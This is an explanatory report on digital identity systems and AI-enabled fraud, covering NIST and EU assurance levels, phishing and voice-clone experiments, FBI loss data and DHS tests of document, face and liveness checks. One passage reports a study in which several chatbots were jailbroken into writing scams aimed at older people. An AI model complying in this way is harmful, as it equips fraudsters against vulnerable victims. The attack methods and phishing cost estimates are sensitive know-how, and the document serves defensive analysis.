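# Digital identity systems as a defence against AI-enabled impersonation, deepfake fraud and phishing

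## How digital identity works and where impersonators attack it

A digital identity is a set of facts that identifies one person within an online service, such as a name and date of birth at a tax office, a customer number at a bank, or a username on a forum. Most people have many, and some, like the forum username, need not be linked to a legal name. Digital identity systems are the documents, databases, keys and procedures that connect such a record to the right person, both when an organisation creates the record and each time someone claims to be its owner. Banks, employers and governments need these systems because they cannot see who is at the other end of an internet connection.

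Impersonators try to get through or around these systems by posing as someone else. Impersonation is far older than the internet, but generative AI (software that produces text, images, sound and video on request) has made it easier to fake a moving face, a familiar voice, a scanned driving licence or a letter in a bank's house style. How much this helps a criminal depends on the check. A fake may pass a check based on how something looks or sounds, but a better image generator does not help anyone obtain the secret key that other checks require.

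Much of the vocabulary of digital identity comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In July 2025, after almost four years of work and nearly 6,000 public comments, NIST released the fourth revision of its digital identity guidelines, SP 800-63-4. This was the first major revision since 2017. Its additions include controls against forged media and against fake video fed directly into an identity check. NIST writes the guidelines mainly for federal agencies, but private firms may adopt them.

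### Three roles and two checks

Suppose Ana, who has a driving licence, wants to open a bank account from home. The agency that made the licence is the issuer, which states facts about her and vouches for them. Ana is the holder. The bank, which acts on those facts, is the relying party. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes technical standards for the web, uses nearly the same scheme. Its *Verifiable Credentials Overview* (2025) gives the example of a university that issues degrees to graduates, who hold them and show them to others. W3C calls the party that checks the "verifier". NIST's *Digital Identity Model* usually uses that word more narrowly, for the function that confirms a sign-in, so "relying party" is the less confusing term for an organisation like the bank.

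One organisation can have several roles. Ana's bank relies on the licensing agency when she applies. Afterwards, it registers her sign-in method, checks it, and relies on its own check. It could also hire a specialist to handle identity proofing and sign-ins.

Before Ana has an account, the bank carries out identity proofing, the check that she is who she claims to be. Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Identity Guidelines*, the proofing volume of the NIST suite, divide it into three steps:

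1. Resolution. The bank collects enough information to single Ana out from everyone else it might serve: her name, date of birth, address, a government number and a picture of her licence.
2. Validation. The bank confirms that the licence is genuine and compares the details on it with a source it trusts, such as the licensing agency's own records.
3. Verification. The bank confirms that the applicant is the person to whom the agency issued the licence, for instance by comparing her face with the photograph.

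The bank then enrols Ana by creating the account, registering at least one means of signing in, and sending a notice to an address it has validated. If a thief had applied with her licence, that notice might be her first sign of the fraud.

Ana does all this alone with her phone. The guidelines call this remote unattended proofing, which means that no employee takes part and the bank controls neither the place nor the device. She could instead have joined a video session with an agent, used a kiosk, or visited a branch.

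When Ana returns a week later to pay a bill, the bank carries out the other check, authentication. It has already established who she is, so it now only needs to know whether the person at the login page is the one who enrolled. The evidence comes in three kinds, which the guidelines call factors: something she knows (a password), something she has (a phone or a hardware key) and something she is (a fingerprint or face). Multi-factor authentication requires two different kinds, so a password plus a PIN counts as only one factor. Under the NIST rules, a face or fingerprint counts only alongside a physical device, and voice comparison does not count at all.

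Strong authentication does not fix a mistake made in identity proofing. If a thief opened the account in Ana's name, even a very strong sign-in method will protect the thief's access and lock Ana out.

### Signatures and challenges

A password is a shared secret. Ana types it, the bank keeps a record to compare it against, and whoever learns it can use it. Public-key cryptography removes the need to share a secret. Ana's phone generates a pair of mathematically related keys. The private key stays under her control, and the bank receives the public key, which does not have to be secret. The phone can sign a message with the private key. Anyone with the public key can check the signature but cannot produce one.

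That leaves a gap, because a signature by itself gives no protection against replay, as NIST's *Glossary* notes. If Ana's phone signed the same words every time, a thief who recorded Monday's answer could send it again on Tuesday. The remedy is a challenge, a random number that the bank picks afresh for each sign-in. Following the scheme in NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, with a PIN as the second factor, the exchange runs roughly like this:

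1. The bank's server generates a random challenge *c*, at least 64 bits long, and sends it to Ana's phone.
2. Ana enters her PIN, and the phone computes a signature *s* = Sign(private key, *c*).
3. The server computes Verify(public key, *c*, *s*) and lets her in only if the signature is valid for that challenge.

A 64-bit challenge can take 2⁶⁴ values, about 18 billion billion, so in practice the same one will never come up twice. A signature is valid only for the challenge it was made for.

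Freshness alone does not defeat a fake website, however. The six-digit code from an authenticator app is also fresh, and NIST counts it as resistant to replay. But a criminal who has lured Ana to a copy of the bank's site can ask her for the code and enter it on the real site seconds later. NIST therefore does not accept any method as phishing-resistant if the user copies out the answer by hand. To qualify, the protocol must also tie the answer to the genuine site or to the particular connection. Passkeys, which are sign-in keys that each belong to one website, do this.

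Issuers can use the same mathematics to sign documents. A licensing agency signs the statements in a digital licence with its private key, and a bank checks them with the agency's public key. If a forger changes one digit of the birth date, the signature is no longer valid. A signed set of statements like this is called a credential, and a phone app that stores it is called a wallet. NIST requires its highest class of identity evidence to carry a signature from the issuer.

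A valid signature proves only that somebody used the key, not that Ana was holding the phone or understood what she was approving.

### Assurance levels

An assurance level is a grade for how strictly an organisation proofed or authenticated a person. Services need different levels, and NIST has organisations choose theirs by working out how much harm a failure would do. The US guidelines grade the two checks separately, with identity assurance levels (IAL) for proofing, defined by Temoshok and colleagues, and authentication assurance levels (AAL) for sign-in, defined in NIST's *Authentication Assurance Levels*. In the EU, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1502* (2015) sets three levels for the electronic identity schemes that member states notify to the European Commission: low, substantial and high.

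| US proofing | US sign-in | EU |
|---|---|---|
| **IAL1:** checks core details against trusted records and takes steps to link them to the applicant | **AAL1:** one factor is enough, even a password | **Low:** the issuer may assume that the evidence is genuine; one factor |
| **IAL2:** more evidence, and stricter checks that the applicant is its rightful owner | **AAL2:** two factors; the service must offer a phishing-resistant option | **Substantial:** normally a check of the evidence or an identity document shown at registration; two kinds of factor, and a proof that changes at each sign-in |
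| **IAL3:** an on-site session with a trained agent, who collects a biometric such as a face image or fingerprint | **AAL3:** two factors, one of them a phishing-resistant key that cannot leave its hardware | **High:** normally a comparison of the person with an official photograph or biometric; protection against copying and against highly capable attackers |

The rows match by rank only, so IAL2 is not equivalent to the EU's "substantial". An EU level covers both enrolment and sign-in, and a scheme must generally meet every requirement of a level to claim it, so careless proofing lowers the overall level even when the cryptography is excellent. A US service can combine a modest proofing level with the strictest sign-in level. NIST mostly lists methods, while the Commission's sign-in rules require resistance to attackers of "enhanced-basic", "moderate" or "high" potential. The Commission's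 approach in principle lets the required strength rise as attackers improve, but it leaves assessors to decide what strength is currently enough.

AAL2 is the most important level for impersonation. A service at that level must offer a phishing-resistant method, but members of the public do not have to use it. A customer who signs in with a password and a typed code satisfies AAL2 and can still lose the account to a fake website. Only AAL3 requires everyone to use a phishing-resistant method.

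The proofing levels correspond to kinds of attacker. Temoshok and colleagues aim IAL1 at attacks that scale easily, such as bots opening accounts in bulk with stolen personal data. IAL2 adds protection against basic forgeries, stolen documents and simpler forms of deception. Only IAL3 addresses advanced forgery, and it requires the applicant to appear in person at a site the organisation controls. That division made sense when a convincing forgery took skill and time. If software lets people who could previously manage only basic forgeries produce advanced ones, some of the attackers IAL3 is meant to stop will start appearing at services that require only IAL2.

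### Names for the attacks

Phishing means tricking a person into presenting a password, code or other means of sign-in to an attacker posing as the real service. NIST's definition applies however the victim reached the attacker, whether through an email or a poisoned search result.

A deepfake is an image, video or recording made or altered with AI so that it appears to show a real person doing or saying something they did not. A voice clone is artificial speech modelled on recordings of a particular person. Criminals can use both in different settings, including ordinary phone calls that involve no identity system.

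Criminals can attack a camera-based identity check in two ways. In a presentation attack, they hold a mask, a printed photograph or a screen playing a video up to the lens. In an injection attack, they bypass the lens and feed forged images or video into the software as if the camera had recorded them. Remote proofing is vulnerable to injection because applicants use their own phones. A liveness check, which tests whether a live person is in front of the camera, addresses masks and screens fairly directly. It may be of little use when the images did not come through the camera, so defending against injection also requires establishing where the images came from.

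In synthetic identity fraud, the fraudster combines pieces of personal information, some of them possibly real, into a person who does not exist. The fraudster may open a credit card under the invented name just to start a credit history. There is no victim in the usual sense who might be alerted by an unexpected letter. If the forged document shows the fraudster's own face, the fraudster may well pass a face comparison too, and looking the person up in official records is then more likely to catch the fraud.

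NIST's *Threats and Security Considerations* sorts threats to identity proofing into four categories. Impersonation is posing as another real person. False or fraudulent representation covers invented people and false claims, such as claiming to live in a state to get a benefit it pays. Social engineering is deceiving or coercing a real person into a step that gives the attacker control of the resulting account, as when a fake employer asks a job applicant for identity documents. Infrastructure attacks target the computers and staff behind the service, and NIST leaves these to general security guidance.

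AI is not among the four. NIST states that it gives no guidance on AI as a separate type of threat, and that its controls address specific threats that attackers may carry out or scale up with AI tools. In one of its examples, an attacker combines a stolen driving licence with a deepfake video of the person pictured on it. The reasoning is sound for a single attack, because a query to the licensing agency exposes an invented licence number whether the forger worked by hand or used an image model. It holds less well for any check that relied on forgery being laborious, because AI tools mean the check will face good fakes more often.

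### Four points of attack

Checks on photographed documents, face comparisons, liveness checks and an employee's impression on a video call all judge appearance, whether or not they are automated. Passkeys, hardware security keys and signed credentials test whether someone holds a cryptographic key. Passwords and one-time codes belong to neither group, and criminals don't need to forge them because they can usually get them by asking the user.

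To open an account as Ana, an attacker must get through identity proofing, which depends heavily on appearance when it is remote and unattended. The attacker needs an image of her licence, a face that passes for hers, and her personal details, which may be for sale after a data breach. Checking those details against records does little to stop the attack, because the stolen details are correct. If proofing relied on a signed digital licence, the attacker would need Ana's phone as well as her likeness.

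An attacker who wants to sign in as Ana needs a different method, usually phishing for whatever she can be persuaded to type. Imitating her face is of limited use to a remote attacker if the bank requires a key held on her phone. However, malicious software on her device can sometimes use the key without her consent, and thieves can steal the phone.

If Ana loses that phone, she has to go through account recovery. NIST describes the replacement of lost sign-in methods as "the weak point in many authentication mechanisms", partly because call centres are expensive and organisations cut spending on the fallback. NIST's rules allow saved or freshly sent recovery codes, codes sent to a trusted friend, and a repeat of part of the identity proofing, and they require a notice to the account holder every time. An attacker who cannot use Ana's key can report it lost and then face a document and face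 check, so an account protected by a cryptographic key may still be open to someone who can pass a check based on appearance. Where a human agent handles the request, the attacker can also persuade the agent to grant access. An attacker can also persuade a mobile operator to redirect Ana's number, and with it her text-message codes.

Finally, the criminal can deceive Ana instead of attacking the bank's identity system. She gets a call in her son's voice saying he is in trouble and needs money within the hour. She opens the app, signs in with her own key and sends it. Every check passes correctly because she really is Ana. This is authorised fraud, in which the deceived victim makes or approves the payment, and stricter proofing or a higher AAL would not stop it. NIST sets a similar limit on its sign-in levels, which protect against the theft of secrets but not against a customer who willingly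 hands them over. The identity in doubt on the call is the son's, and Ana can check it only by listening to the voice.

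## What generative AI has changed in phishing and impersonation

Researchers study AI impersonation mostly by experiment. They send people harmless phishing emails or play them cloned voices, and count how many are fooled. This allows a fair comparison between AI-generated and human attempts, but the experiments end before anyone loses money. Crime statistics cover real losses, but victims often cannot tell the police whether the criminal used AI. Security companies publish counts of the attacks they detect on their customers, which are the hardest figures to interpret.

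### Phishing emails

Most phishing experiments measure the click rate, the share of recipients who open the link in an email. A click shows only that the email led the recipient to the fake website, not that the attacker obtained a password.

In 2023, people were still clearly better than machines at writing phishing emails. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) tested several kinds on 112 participants. Emails written by the language model GPT drew clicks from 30–44% of recipients, compared with 69–79% for emails that people wrote using a set of expert rules and 19–28% for generic phishing emails.

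A year later, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) found in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* that automated spear phishing (phishing tailored to its target) drew the same click rate as emails written by human experts. They recruited 101 people around universities, told them to expect targeted marketing emails, and split them at random into four groups of about 25. In the group that got an ordinary spam email, 12% clicked, compared with 54% in the group that got an email by human experts. For the third group, software searched the web for each person, compiled a profile and wrote a personal email with no human help, and 54% clicked. In the fourth group, where a human could correct the software's work, 56% clicked.

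The AI and expert emails did about equally well, but the groups were so small that the margin of error on the difference is roughly 28 percentage points either way. The software had also researched each target and referred to their work in its emails, while the experts wrote one email for their whole group, offering places on interdisciplinary research projects. The result is still worrying, because few criminals have time to research thousands of people by hand.

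Heiding and Lermen (2025) worked with Reuters on a test with 108 older volunteers in California, described in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* They first used 240 requests to check whether six chatbots would write scams aimed at older people. Claude and GPT-5 complied least often. Each of the other four complied with at least one style of request 70% of the time or more. Meta's model wrote a fake charity offer of free coffee even though the request said the goal was to "scam users for money".

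The team then sent the volunteers 268 AI-written emails, and 12 people, or 11%, clicked on at least one. Five of the nine email designs drew clicks, according to the Reuters report republished by the insurance trade publication Carrier Management (2025). The test shows that chatbots anyone could use in 2025 wrote scams that worked on some older people. The volunteers knew they were in a study about emails, which may have made them more careful. Nobody received a scam written by a person, so the test cannot show whether AI made the emails more effective.

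*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) is by far the largest of these trials, covering 7,741 employees of a German university. The software started with only an email address. It searched the web for the address and downloaded the first five results. One language model extracted information about the target, a second wrote a profile, and a third chose a plausible sender, such as a conference organiser, and composed the email. All the models were small enough to run on a single graphics card. For comparison, a senior researcher wrote 100 personalised emails by hand, with five minutes to research each target and two minutes to write.

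The handwritten emails had the highest click rate, at 24.2%, compared with 10.0% for AI-personalised emails, 3.7% for a generic AI email and 4.1% for a generic template written by a person. Czybik and colleagues conclude that AI personalisation almost triples the click rate, but most of those who got a generic email were employees about whom the search had found nothing. Among employees with public information, generic emails had click rates of 3.3% to 7.6% across subgroups, so personalisation probably comes closer to doubling the rate. Some of that gain may also come from the subject matter, since the generic template was about a password and the personal emails were mostly academic invitations.

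More information about a target did not make the software's emails more effective. Employees with the longest profiles clicked about half as often as the rest. The researchers attribute this to the models paraphrasing long profiles and drifting away from the specific facts that make an email convincing.

| Trial | Participants | Generic email | Targeted, by a person | Targeted, by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
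| Heiding and colleagues | 101 people around universities | 12% | 54% | 54% |
| Czybik and colleagues | 7,741 university staff | 3.7–4.1% | 24.2% | 10.0% |

The two rows are not comparable, because the German staff had received phishing training and a warning that a test was coming, while the American volunteers expected marketing. Stronger models would probably have done better in the German trial, since ChatGPT produced better profiles than the researchers' own models when they tried it on a few volunteers.

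Software does not reliably catch these emails either. The German university's spam filter flagged one of the 3,949 it examined. But when Heiding and colleagues asked Claude whether emails looked suspicious, it flagged 97% of 363 phishing emails and none of 18 legitimate ones. Eighteen is too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. A filter that wrongly flagged 15% of genuine mail, which is too much for any office to tolerate, would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of flagging none of the 18.

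### What a victim costs

The German trial supplies most of the numbers for a rough estimate of what AI does to a criminal's costs. Suppose a criminal has 4,000 work addresses and can find some public information about each owner. The cost per victim is

cost per message ÷ (click rate × share of clickers who lose money)

Heiding and colleagues estimate that sending a message costs one cent, and I use their figure for the average Russian wage, $5.47 an hour, to value the criminal's time. Personalising a message takes seven minutes by hand or three cents' worth of computing. In Czybik and colleagues' trial, the click rate was 24.2% for messages personalised by hand and 10% for those personalised by AI. I assume 5% for a generic email. The weakest assumption is that 2.35% of people who click go on to lose money. Heiding and colleagues took that number from legitimate online marketing because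 they could find no credible figure for fraud.

| | Generic template | Personalised by hand | Personalised by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Working time** | almost none | 467 hours | almost none |
| **Total cost** | $40 | $2,593 | $160 |
| **Clicks** | 200 | 968 | 400 |
| **Victims** | 4.7 | 22.7 | 9.4 |
| **Cost per victim** | $9 | $114 | $17 |

AI cuts the cost per victim of personalised phishing from $114 to $17. At the average US wage of $34.55 an hour, the handwritten version would cost about $710. Generic templates still cost the least per victim, and criminals could send them in bulk long before language models existed. AI lets them get about twice as many victims from the same list for an extra $120.

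At $136 per victim, an industry estimate that Heiding and colleagues use, the AI campaign makes a profit of about $1,100, compared with $600 for the generic one and $500 for the handwritten one, which takes 467 hours' work. These figures exclude the cost of building the software, which they estimate at $16,120. At the German click rate, a criminal would have to send about 58,000 messages to recover that cost. Heiding and colleagues calculate about 10,000 because they assume that more than half of recipients click. An organised group could send either number, and a criminal who buys or copies a finished tool avoids most of the development cost.

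### Voices and faces

In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) tested a situation similar to that of a parent deciding whether a caller who sounds like their son is really him. They cloned the voices of 220 people from two short recordings of each person, using a commercial service that cost as little as $5 a month.

In the first experiment, 304 listeners judged whether pairs of clips came from the same person, without being told that some of the voices were artificial. The typical listener answered "same person" 83% of the time when one clip was real and the other was a cheap clone of the same speaker, compared with 11% when the clips came from two different people with similar voices.

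In the second experiment, 300 listeners knew that some clips were artificial and had to pick them out. They missed 39% of the clones and called 33% of the real voices fake. At those rates, someone who hung up on every voice that sounded artificial would cut off about a third of genuine callers and still talk to about four in ten of the clones.

These listeners did not know the speakers, and a parent may well do better with a child's voice. They also did better with longer clips, and the average clip lasted only about five seconds. But they sat at a computer with nothing at stake, whereas a real victim hears the voice over the phone and in a panic.

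Later studies are not much more encouraging. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, listeners tended to label voice clones as human. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed listeners' brain responses to artificial speech but did not make them better at identifying it.

In most earlier studies, people did no better than guessing when they tried to tell AI-generated still images of faces from real photographs. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, 2026) reports that 172 participants, all aged 18 to 30, did better than chance on both faces and voices after seeing and hearing labelled examples. It found no evidence that people who were good at spotting fake faces were also good at spotting fake voices. Participants' confidence somewhat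 predicted their accuracy with faces but not with voices, so a bank employee who feels sure that a caller is genuine may be no more likely to be right.

Results for video are more mixed. Barrington and colleagues cite studies in which viewers barely beat chance, and one on political speeches in which viewers were right at least 80% of the time. Viewers of political speeches are usually familiar with the speaker, but a bank employee is not familiar with a new customer.

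### What the loss figures record

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records just over a million complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025, with reported losses of $20.9 billion, up 26% from 2024. For the first time, the report also gives separate figures for complaints involving AI. There were 22,364 of these, about 2% of the total, with reported losses of $893 million, about 4% of the total.

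The FBI applies the label "AI Related" to any complaint that "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". The 4% therefore depends on what victims noticed and chose to mention, and does not measure AI's share of cybercrime. In *Securing digital financial assets from AI-driven fraud, a shared mission*, Qasim, a bank examiner at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, calls the figure conservative for this reason. Few people who receive a fluent phishing email can know whether AI wrote it.

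The label could also include scams in which the criminals used no AI. Investment scams account for $632 million of the AI losses. Some use celebrity deepfakes or chatbot conversations, but the FBI's definition would also cover a victim who put money into a fake "AI trading" scheme run without AI. The true figure is probably higher than 4%, but nobody can say by how much. The FBI argues that the gap between $632 million and the $8.6 billion lost to all investment scams shows that many victims do not realise AI was involved, but the gap would look the same if most of those scams involved no AI.

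Recorded losses are small for the frauds that people most often associate with deepfakes. Businesses reported about $30 million in AI-related losses to business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as an executive or supplier to redirect a payment. That is 1% of all losses to that crime. Calls that imitate a relative in distress, like the one from Ana's "son", cost victims a little over $5 million.

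The trend in total losses also leaves AI's effect unclear. Reported losses rose by 64% in 2021 and 49% in 2022, before chatbots were in wide use, and by between 21% and 33% in each year since. Phishing complaints fell from about 300,000 in 2023 to 191,561 in 2025, though that may reflect changes in what people report or how the FBI sorts complaints. AI could still have had a large effect, since losses might have grown even more slowly without it.

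Italy's Financial Intelligence Unit, which collects reports of suspicious transactions from banks, has also seen a significant rise in these reports, according to Boffa's *Suspicious reports surge ‘significantly’ due to scams and AI-driven fraud*. The unit attributes the rise to scams and online fraud, and describes criminals using AI to forge documents and impersonate politicians and central bankers. This is useful evidence about methods, but it does not quantify AI's contribution to the rise.

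The FBI's totals also suggest a limit to what identity systems can do. Investment scams make up 41% of the losses, mostly through cryptocurrency schemes. These schemes are largely authorised fraud, which a stricter login would not stop. The FBI attributes $360 million in losses to account takeovers by criminals posing as bank support staff, and $186 million to identity theft.

### Vendors' percentages

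Companies that sell identity checks often announce large percentage rises in deepfakes, but a company can detect more deepfakes simply because it has won new customers and runs more checks. If it found 100 deepfakes in one million checks one year and 1,000 in ten million the next, the number would rise by 900% while the rate stayed at one in 10,000. Even the rate could rise without any change in what criminals were doing if some of the new customers were cryptocurrency exchanges, which attract more fraud than most businesses.

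The count also depends on how the company decides that something is a deepfake. A new detector may find fakes that the old one missed, and the company would then report a rise in crime when only its detection had improved. False alarms can also outnumber real cases. A detector that wrongly flags one genuine applicant in 1,000 would produce about 10,000 false alarms in ten million checks, ten times the number in the example. The best fakes go undetected, and the company counts them as genuine customers. A percentage is of little use without the number of checks behind it, the mix of customers, and some account of how people confirmed the flagged cases.

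Such figures also appear in good research. Czybik and colleagues cite Barracuda Networks, which sells email security, for the claim that spear phishing makes up 0.1% of phishing emails but is linked to 66% of data breaches. Both numbers depend on how the company sorted the emails and traced the breaches.

### Which changes are well established

The evidence is strongest on cost and scale. Czybik and colleagues produced thousands of personalised emails for about three cents each, and these worked better on trained staff than generic ones did. There is also little doubt that AI writes fluently. When Heiding and colleagues asked recipients what had made an email seem trustworthy, the AI and expert emails scored equally well on presentation, so the advice to look for bad spelling is no longer much use. It is less clear that AI writes better phishing emails than a skilled person. The AI emails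 did worse in the German trial, though the models were small.

AI's share of total losses remains unknown, and better complaint forms would not help much, because victims cannot report AI use they did not notice. A bank can choose its defences without this figure, because it is enough to know that customers and staff often cannot tell a fake from the real thing. For email, Heiding and Lermen similarly recommend cryptographic proof of the sender, because a malicious message and a legitimate one can be word for word the same.

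## Checking documents and faces remotely

Bank staff often cannot tell a fake face from a real one, so remote identity checks rely mostly on software. For example, a customer might photograph their driving licence and take a selfie. The software then checks whether the licence is genuine, its details match official records, the selfie matches the portrait on the licence, and a live person was in front of the camera.

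A criminal who wants to open an account in Ana's name can imitate her, using her licence or a copy of it and a fake version of her face. Alternatively, the criminal can forge a licence with Ana's details and their own photograph, then take an ordinary selfie. A liveness check does nothing against the second approach, because the selfie shows a real person.

NIST's *Identity Proofing Requirements* uses "shall" for obligations and "should" for recommendations, which an organisation can ignore and still claim to follow the guidelines. NIST sets five numerical limits for the automated steps, all of them obligations:

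| Step | Error | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| **Document validation** | accepting a fraudulent document | 1 in 10 |
| | rejecting a genuine document | 1 in 10 |
| **Face match** | matching two different people (false match) | 1 in 10,000 |
| | failing to match the same person (false non-match) | 1 in 100 |
| **Liveness check** | accepting an impostor's attack | under 7 in 100 |

The best public evidence on whether products meet such limits comes from the Remote Identity Validation Rally, which the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ran at a test facility in Maryland. The results came out in early 2026. DHS does not name the companies, so the only ones publicly known are those that identified themselves, usually to advertise a good result.

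### Capturing and validating the document

A criminal may have Ana's stolen licence, a forged plastic card, a picture of a licence on a screen, or only an image file. NIST requires live capture, in which the bank's software takes the picture during the session, and a check that a physical document is in front of the camera. These requirements stop a criminal from uploading an edited scan, but they give less protection against an injection attack.

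The software then looks for the layout, typefaces and security printing of a genuine licence. If the document has a barcode or a machine-readable zone (the lines of letters and chevrons on a passport), NIST requires checking it against the printed text. This catches a forger who changed only the printed date of birth, but not one who also changed the barcode.

The document limits are a thousand times looser than the limit on false face matches, but most products in the Rally still failed to meet them. Five of the seven document systems accepted too many fakes and four rejected too many genuine documents, according to the trade publication Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*. The Rally's threshold was 10%, the same as NIST's limit, according to Microblink's *How Federal Benchmarking Exposed Real Separation in Identity Verification*.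 Only Microblink's system met it for both kinds of error, accepting 0.88% of fakes and rejecting 3.15% of genuine documents. Another system rejected 0.6% of genuine documents but accepted 13.8% of fakes. The worst rejected more than 97% of genuine documents and accepted more than 10% of fakes, so it was more likely to accept a fake than a genuine document.

A DHS investigations laboratory helped to supply the Rally's forgeries, which may be better or worse than those a bank receives. Microblink reports that the test included more than 2,000 genuine documents from 23 states and Washington, DC, while Biometric Update mentions only Maryland and California. Either way, a bank with foreign customers has to recognise many more designs than the Rally covered.

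NIST requires organisations to have independent laboratories test their face-matching and liveness software periodically. It only recommends such testing for software that checks documents, although the Rally found the worst results in that category. An organisation can also have trained staff inspect documents, by video if necessary. NIST requires it to reassess those staff every year but sets no limit on their error rate.

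### Documents made with image generators

In *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?*, Vinogradov (2026) tried to forge documents with publicly available image generators, much as an unskilled criminal might. Documents generated from scratch were poor. Several generators put a bear on a "California" licence, the text was often gibberish, and the fingers holding the card were deformed.

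The generators did better with a clean template to edit. When Vinogradov asked them to show the card on a table or replace its portrait, they reproduced its general look but smoothed over fine security patterns, garbled tiny lettering and changed the texture of parts they had not been asked to edit. In the table scenes, they also got the card's size and perspective wrong. The new portraits looked like digital photographs, without the dots of an inkjet printer or the texture of laser engraving. Vinogradov concludes that these generators pose a limited threat where someone examines material and texture.

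That conclusion rests on one expert's inspection of selected examples. Vinogradov did not submit the images to any verification service, and newer generators may make fewer of these mistakes. Missing details also help reveal a forgery only if the photograph is clear. Blurring or heavy compression removes the fine printing from a picture of a genuine licence too, so a bank that accepts poor pictures gives up much of its ability to catch forgeries.

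A forger doesn't have to generate the whole document. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (Das, Kumar C and Ramachandra, 2026) describes OnlyFake, an underground site that sold fake passports and driving licences for about $15 each. Its operator pleaded guilty after selling more than 10,000. The paper calls the documents AI-generated, but Vinogradov suspects the site mostly used ordinary editing software to paste new details into templates, and used AI for extras such as portraits and signatures. Either way, buyers reportedly used the documents to pass checks at several financial companies.

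The quality of a forged identity card depends partly on its language. In 200 attempts to insert text into identity cards, Das and colleagues got correctly formed characters in 98% of English fields, 12% of Chinese fields and 6% of Bengali fields. A detector that looks for malformed characters would therefore be more useful on a Bengali card than on an English one.

They also tested how well nine publicly available models, including specialised detectors and the general-purpose models GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, could distinguish fake documents from genuine ones. They printed 140 synthetic cards on plastic, photographed each with four devices, and added 136 pictures of genuine documents. With the threshold set to accept 10% of the fakes, as NIST allows, the best model rejected 26% of genuine documents, and four models rejected more than 90%. When the threshold was tightened to accept only 1% of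 the fakes, every model rejected more than 70% of genuine documents.

None of the nine could meet NIST's two document limits at once. Commercial systems should do better, because companies can train them on large private collections of real documents, and general-purpose models have improved since GPT-5. But Microblink's is the only Rally result that clearly supports this.

### Comparing the details with records

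The bank next compares the name, date of birth and licence number with official records. This may expose an invented customer, but not a criminal using Ana's stolen details.

Some criminals with incomplete or outdated details try to correct them through the application form, changing one item at a time until the error message disappears. NIST therefore requires organisations to prevent unsuccessful applicants from working out which details were right.

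Comparing text also misses a changed photograph. If the agency confirms only Ana's name, date of birth and licence number, a forged licence with those details and the criminal's face will pass. The selfie will match that licence too, so of the steps described so far, only document validation could have stopped this criminal.

### Matching the selfie to the portrait

Face-matching software compares the selfie with the portrait and calculates a similarity score, *s*. It reports a match if *s* is at or above a threshold, *t*. Testers measure two error rates:

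- false match rate = the share of comparisons between different people in which *s* ≥ *t*
- false non-match rate = the share of comparisons of the same person in which *s* < *t*

Raising the match threshold produces fewer false matches but more false non-matches, so neither error rate is very informative without the other. NIST limits how far accuracy may differ between demographic groups.

The false match rate measures how often a face matcher would accept a criminal who presents Ana's licence with an unaltered selfie. It doesn't cover deepfakes, because the test pairs are ordinary pictures of two different people. A good deepfake of Ana contains her features, so it should get a high score, and a more accurate matcher may accept it more reliably. If the licence carries the criminal's own photograph, the match is correct. NIST therefore warns that face comparison does not by itself prevent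 attacks with forged media.

Matchers did much better in the Rally than document systems. DHS tested 16 of them with 1,632 volunteers and three models of phone, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. Ten met all the thresholds and five met the stricter goals. Paravision's matcher produced 26 false matches in nearly eight million comparisons of different people, or about one in 300,000. Three systems failed to match more than half of the pairs of images of the same person, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*. A researcher at the test facility thought configuration problems might explain some of the failures.

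When the two people had similar demographic characteristics, the false match rate was 11 times higher for the median system. With the same increase, a matcher that just met NIST's limit would falsely match about one such pair in 900. Only seven of the 16 systems had acceptable rates in this test. This is the more realistic test of a stolen licence, because a criminal with a stack of them can choose the one whose owner they most resemble.

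Banks can also compare a new applicant's face with those of all their existing customers, which could expose a fraudster who has opened several accounts under different names. NIST allows such searches but does not require them. Its rules allow a false match in at most one search in 1,000, and a person must review any match before the bank turns the applicant away, because the match could be the applicant's twin.

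### Checking for a live person

NIST requires a liveness check whenever an organisation collects a face image remotely. The software looks for signs such as blinking, natural movement and depth, which a printed photograph lacks and a mask or screen only partly reproduces. Some products ask the user to turn their head or follow a dot, while others analyse an ordinary selfie.

In the Rally's active liveness test, volunteers used six complete systems on phones. In its passive test, 12 systems analysed images DHS had already collected. The results varied widely, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*.

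Three of the six active systems met the threshold for stopping attacks, and two met the threshold for letting real people through. A system that Biometric Update attributes to the company Idemia met every threshold. It accepted 3.3% of attacks, rejected 4.8% of real people and took 23 seconds on average. *Identy.io achieves zero attack acceptance in DHS RIVR face liveness evaluation* (2026), the company's own announcement, reports that its system accepted no attacks, including those that needed specialised hardware. The system wrongly rejected 3.4% of people on Android phones and about 6% on iPhones, which was above the 5% threshold.

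Only one of the 12 passive systems, Paravision's, stopped enough attacks. It accepted 1.7% of them and rejected fewer than 0.5% of real people. Eight of the 12 were good at letting real people through, so most of the systems that failed were too lenient. Identy.io says several systems in the Rally accepted even the simplest class of attack.

A system that scores zero may still be beatable. One that accepts 2% of attacks will quite often stop 100 in a row, and criminals can keep trying new methods after the test. All of the Rally's attacks were presentation attacks, so the results do not show how these systems handle injected video.

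### An example with 10,000 applicants

Suppose 10,000 people apply to a bank whose software performs exactly at NIST's limits, and 100 of them are criminals. Each criminal has a forged document and a deepfake or mask good enough to pass the face match. The document check accepts one in ten of the forgeries, which leaves 10 criminals. The liveness check accepts 7% of those, which leaves

100 × 0.1 × 0.07 = 0.7

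So fewer than one criminal in 100 gets an account.

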